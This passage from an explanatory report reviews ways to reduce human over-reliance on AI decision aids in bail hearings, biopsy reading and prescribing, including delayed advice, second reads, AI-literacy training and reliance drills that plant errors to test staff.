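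These experiments recruited about 20 doctors per condition online. After each case, the doctors learned the right answer and then rated their trust, neither of which normally happens in a clinic. Srinivasan and Thomason also tried to infer trust from people's behaviour instead of asking them, but could not do it accurately enough.

An institution could instead withhold an aid's advice from all staff in the kinds of case where the advice does harm. To identify those cases, the institution would need to compare decisions made with and without the advice, as the Dane County trial did for a judge's bail decisions. Staff might learn to treat missing advice as a sign of uncertainty, but this could be useful if it made them examine the case more carefully.

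### Training and planted errors

AI-literacy courses teach people how AI systems fail and how to question their output. The physicians in Qazi and colleagues' 2025 trial had taken a 20-hour course, and planted errors still lowered their scores. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* suggests that physicians may benefit more from AI when they have such training. They could do so by making better use of correct advice, even if they get no better at resisting wrong advice.

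Buçinca and colleagues cite research on diagnosis that suggests prompting people as they make a decision works better than teaching them about bias beforehand. A course could also include practice. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which medical students heard a lecture on AI's limits and then worked with a chatbot.

*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes testing staff on the job with *reliance drills*, in which an organisation secretly puts mistakes into an aid's output and sees whether staff notice. This resembles the fake scam emails that companies send to test their employees. One of the paper's examples is an AI that drafts doctors' replies to patients. The organisation would put a harmful mistake in a draft and make sure the mistake never reached a patient. Anyone who missed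 it would get a warning, and further training if they missed another.

The drills are a proposal, and the paper reports no trial of them. Hunter and colleagues warn that drills could make staff anxious, teach them to reject good advice, or cause real harm if nobody stops a mistake in time. A doctor who rejects all advice would pass a drill that counts only missed mistakes, so a fair drill would also count how often staff reject correct advice.

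Drills could also solve the problem of paying people to check a very accurate aid. In the earlier example, a pathologist needed a $5,000 bonus to make a $5 check on an aid that was wrong on 1 slide in 1,000. If the laboratory instead planted an error on 1 slide in 50 and paid only when the pathologist caught one, a $250 bonus would be enough, at an average cost of $5 per slide. This works only if the pathologist can't tell planted errors from real ones.

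### Remedies for bail, biopsies and prescriptions

Professionals have tested some of these remedies in the settings where they would use them, but others have only been tried elsewhere.

| Setting | Remedy | Most relevant test | Professionals in that setting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bail | Decide before seeing the score | Meal pictures, with lay people | No |
| Bail | Show the score only in some cases | Dane County trial | Yes, one judge |
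| Biopsy | Second read | Articulate Pro and the FDA's review of Galen | Yes |
| Biopsy | Planted errors | Logic puzzles, with lay people | No |
| Prescription | Comment after the clinician has made a plan | Penda Health's clinics | Yes |
| Prescription | Explain the recommended drug | Antidepressant experiment | Yes, with no clear benefit |
| Prescription | Colour cues | Written diagnostic cases | Physicians, but not choosing drugs |

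In a bail hearing that lasts a few minutes, the judge has no time for long explanations but could write down a decision before seeing the score. This would take seconds and give researchers a record of the judge's initial decision, which court records lack. It could also make decisions worse, because most of the judges studied by Angelova and colleagues overrode their tool too often, and a judge who has already committed to a decision may be even less willing to change it. A court should therefore find out whether its judges follow the tool too often or override it too often before it adopts a remedy for over-reliance. Showing local results as a frequency, such as "60 of 100 released people with this score were not arrested again", is less likely to push every judge in the same direction.

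Pathologists can read a slide first without the software and then with it, so second reads suit biopsies well. Second reads lose some of the savings from seeing the software's output at the start, such as the drop in extra stains in Articulate Pro. The tests of second reads didn't include a randomized comparison with concurrent reads, so it is unknown how much they reduce over-reliance. Laboratories are well suited to planted errors because they can use stored slides with known diagnoses, with no patient waiting for the result.

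For prescriptions, the most practical arrangement is for the clinician to choose a treatment before the software comments on it, as at Penda Health. Clinicians there made fewer treatment errors with the tool, but the comparison group had no tool, so the trial doesn't show that the order mattered. The software should display most prominently the dangers that a clinician can check quickly, such as an allergy or a drug interaction. In Utah, though, the AI recommends a prescription first and a physician then reviews it. Before reducing this review, the state could add invented requests with a clear reason to refuse, such as pregnancy, and count how many the physicians approve.
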